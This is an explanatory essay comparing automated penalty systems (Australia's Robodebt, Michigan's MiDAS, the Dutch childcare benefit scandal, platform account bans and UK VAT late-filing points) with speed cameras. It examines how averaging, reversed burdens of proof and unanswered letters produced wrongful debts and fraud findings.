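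Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

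YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* gives the 2017 rates, which show what this mistake could cost her. A single person without children received A$538.80 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut it by A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights, the woman's supposed debt is A$6,793.80, or 97% of the benefits she received. The system could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$7,473.18 even though she owes nothing.

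Average-speed cameras also rely on an average, but theirs proves the offence. A driver who averages 40 mph on a 30 mph road must have exceeded 30 somewhere, and it is an offence wherever it happened. An average fortnightly income of A$1,000 also proves that the woman earned at least A$1,000 in some fortnight. But it doesn't show that she earned it in a fortnight when she was claiming benefits, and only income from those fortnights counts.

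Averaging would have worked for people with steady earnings. But only about 5% of people on Newstart and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment, so not all the errors went against the recipient.

### Leaving the recipient to disprove the debt

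The government had been comparing tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Glenn (2017), who led an investigation of the program as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison produced roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. For 2016–17, the department planned 783,000 cases, almost 40 times as many.

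It could do this only by making the person under suspicion do the investigating. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later examined how this worked, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview. Recipients had to explain mismatches going back about five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

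Many people never responded. The letters went to whatever address the department had on file, and some recipients had left the benefits system years before. In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of people made contact. When someone didn't respond, the system treated the average as their real income. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

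Missing replies also made the system look more accurate than it was. About 20% of the people who contacted the department turned out to have no debt, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn rejected the label because the old manual investigations had cleared a similar share. But neither figure covers people who did not reply. Suppose the department wrote to 100 people who owed nothing, and 40 of them sent in payslips. It would clear those 40 and record false debts for the other 60.

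The expansion probably also weakened the grounds for suspicion. Staff had previously picked the cases with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the royal commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The other mismatches were more likely to have innocent explanations. An AI camera has a similar problem when few of the drivers it checks are breaking the law.

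### Four years of warnings

Hardly anybody knew about the fault on England's motorway cameras, which is why it lasted, but Robodebt lasted even though people inside the government had identified the problem before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers the next year did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

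Outside checks then failed to stop the scheme. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available", and ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings. In 2018, a law firm advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The government's most senior legal adviser did not tell it that the method was unlawful until September 2019, when two cases were before the Federal Court.

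Glenn had relied on what officials told him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people whom the royal commission had referred.

According to the Federal Court, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Unlike the woman in the example, some had been overpaid, but the government had no proper evidence of how much. The court heard from people who had gone into hardship or considered suicide, and from a mother whose son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money that she said he did not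 owe.

Compensation has taken far longer than collection did. The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers later appealed that settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) says about 125,000 people will share it, which is an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will start being paid in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped.

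The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and that the government consider a body to audit them. Publication would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who had worked for only half of a year could have seen the mistake in a one-sentence description of the method. An outsider would learn much less from the published code of a large AI model.

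### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan went further and automated the finding that someone had lied. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment insurance agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search for fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the plaintiffs' account of how the system worked.

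MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt did over the fortnights of a year. If the result did not match the claim, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, usually to the claimant's online account. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The system treated a wrong answer, or no reply within ten days, as fraud. The checks went back six years, so some questionnaires went to accounts that people had stopped using.

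Claimants had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had supposedly received $3,000 too much would owe $15,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, said that she learned of the finding against her only when she applied for benefits again, and that she later lost her home.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The full review, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered fraud penalties that people had not appealed, including cases that staff had helped decide.

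| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The investigators' cases were reversed less often, but this is not a fair test of human review, because the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest. Their 44% reversal rate was still far too high. If police had to withdraw 44% of speeding fines after an officer had checked each one, few people would consider the check a safeguard.

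Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid, but the agency was wrong to conclude that they had intended it. Unlike the violations a speed camera detects, fraud requires proof of intent. A mismatch between two records is not such proof, because a claimant may have misread a form or an employer may have reported wages for the wrong week.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified mismatches. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024. Cahoo and the other remaining plaintiffs lost to two agency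 supervisors on appeal because they could not show that the procedures in their own cases had violated clearly established law.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

People, not software, caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare allowance case. The tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to repay the whole year's allowance.

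Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. They can show receipts for only €1,500 of their share, so €500 is missing. Under a proportionate rule, €11,500 of the costs would count and the allowance would fall to about €9,580, so the parents would repay about €420. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would repay the full €10,000, about 24 times as much.

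The tax authority used a risk model to help choose whom to check. The model considered whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. But it was officials who demanded repayment, and they often refused payment plans to parents they had labelled as fraudulent. They said the law left them no choice. The country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed a proportionate reduction. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, and the government resigned in January 2021.

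Human review is not enough if the reviewers have no power to reduce a penalty, or believe they have none. The officials could see a family's circumstances, which a camera reviewer cannot, but this didn't help parents as long as the officials believed they could not reduce the bill. The Florida judge who told a driver that the law left no "wiggle room" was in the same position, though a driver there stood to lose a few hundred dollars. A legislature can make a penalty automatic without using computers if it writes a rule that allows nobody to reduce the penalty.

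### Account bans on online platforms

Large platforms make too many decisions for people to examine each one. They can recognise a copy of a known illegal image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list, which is fairly close to measurement. For anything new, they need a classifier to judge whether a picture or message breaks their rules. Many of those rules are standards, such as bans on harassment or on sexualising children. AI models have trouble even with rules that require little judgement, as the tests on legal citations showed.

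In 2025, BBC News reported that Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored three of the accounts after journalists asked about them. The company says it uses both people and technology to enforce its rules. It had separately admitted that a technical error led it to suspend some Facebook groups. Pinterest said the same year that an internal error had caused it to deactivate accounts.

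A banned user pays no fine but can lose access to years of photographs and messages, and a small business may lose most of its customers. The accusation may be worse than the loss. Someone who gets a speeding notice by mistake can laugh about it with friends, but few people would want to tell anyone that a company had linked them to child abuse.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives banned users some of the protection that drivers have. A platform must explain its reasons and say whether it used automated means. Large platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by machine alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform. The three Instagram users recovered their accounts through the press, a remedy few people can use.

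The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are even harder to interpret than the appeal rates for traffic fines. A spammer with thousands of fake accounts can automatically appeal every ban, which lowers the reversal rate even if the platform treats real people badly. If a platform bans 100 real users by mistake and only 50 appeal, all successfully, the reversal rate is 100%. Another 950 failed appeals from spammers would lower it to 5%. Platforms would need to report bans by type of accusation before anyone could tell whether bans for serious accusations were reliable.

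### The systems nobody investigates

Journalists and inquiries look for disasters, so these cases can't show how often automated penalties go wrong. A country may run hundreds of such systems and have one scandal. By contrast, governments publish figures on cameras for ordinary years as well as bad ones.

Britain's penalties for late VAT returns seem to work acceptably. VAT is a sales tax, and most businesses file a return every three months. Since 2023, the tax authority, HMRC, has given a business one point for each late return. The fourth point brings a £200 penalty, and points normally expire after two years if the business stays below that total. It is easy to check whether a return arrived by the deadline, and a business that files online can keep the receipt. A business owner who was in hospital can ask HMRC to cancel a point and appeal to a tribunal.

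The designers also built leniency into the rule, so a business that is late once pays nothing and doesn't have to ask for an exception. Some businesses with good excuses probably still pay £200 because appealing is too much trouble. And the absence of a scandal is only weak evidence that a system is accurate, since nobody noticed the motorway fault for years.

Australia's earlier data-matching is a better comparison, because it used the same tax records as Robodebt and pursued the same kind of debt. It ran for more than a decade without a comparable crisis. Computers also found the mismatches in that system, but a person had to find out what a mismatch meant before the government demanded money. It also handled far fewer cases, so some of its mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

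### How the cases compare with a speed camera

| System | Is the breach measured or inferred? | What can the person check? | How large is the penalty? | How soon can it be undone? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speed camera | Measured | A photograph with the time, place and speed | Usually a course, or a fine and points | Usually before payment, if the driver contests it | The prosecution proves the speed, and the keeper names the driver |
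| Robodebt | Inferred from average income | An income total, but no explanation of the debt | About A$4,100 on average | Refunds took up to five years, and compensation longer | The recipient had to disprove the debt |
| MiDAS | Inferred from a mismatch and a questionnaire | Often nothing, according to the plaintiffs | Repayment plus four times the amount | Two to four years for most reversals | The claimant had to answer within ten days |
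| Dutch childcare benefit | Missing proof was checked, but fraud was often inferred | Their own receipts | Up to a whole year's allowance | Many years | Parents had to prove every payment |
| Platform bans | Mostly inferred from content | Sometimes only the name of the rule | Loss of the account | From days to never | The user has to persuade the platform |
| Late VAT returns | Measured | The filing receipt | £200 after four late returns | Usually before payment | HMRC proves lateness, and the business proves its excuse |

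Inferring an offence can be fair when the accused person can check the evidence. A camera that detects phone use infers the offence, but the driver can look at the picture and see that the phone was a wallet. The recipient of a Robodebt letter had no such picture, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation. Accurate measurement can still lead to an unfair penalty. In the Dutch case, officials could be right that €500 of receipts was missing and still ruin a family, because the penalty was so disproportionate.

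The systems also differ in how they treat a failure to reply. In England, a keeper who ignores the letter from the police may be convicted of failing to name the driver, as Idris Francis was, but not of speeding. Many American programmes penalise an owner who ignores the notice, but they already have a picture of the violation. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, the agencies used the missing reply as the evidence. A missing reply did not show whether a person had moved house or had something to hide, and the design of the agencies' letters and deadlines made one more likely.
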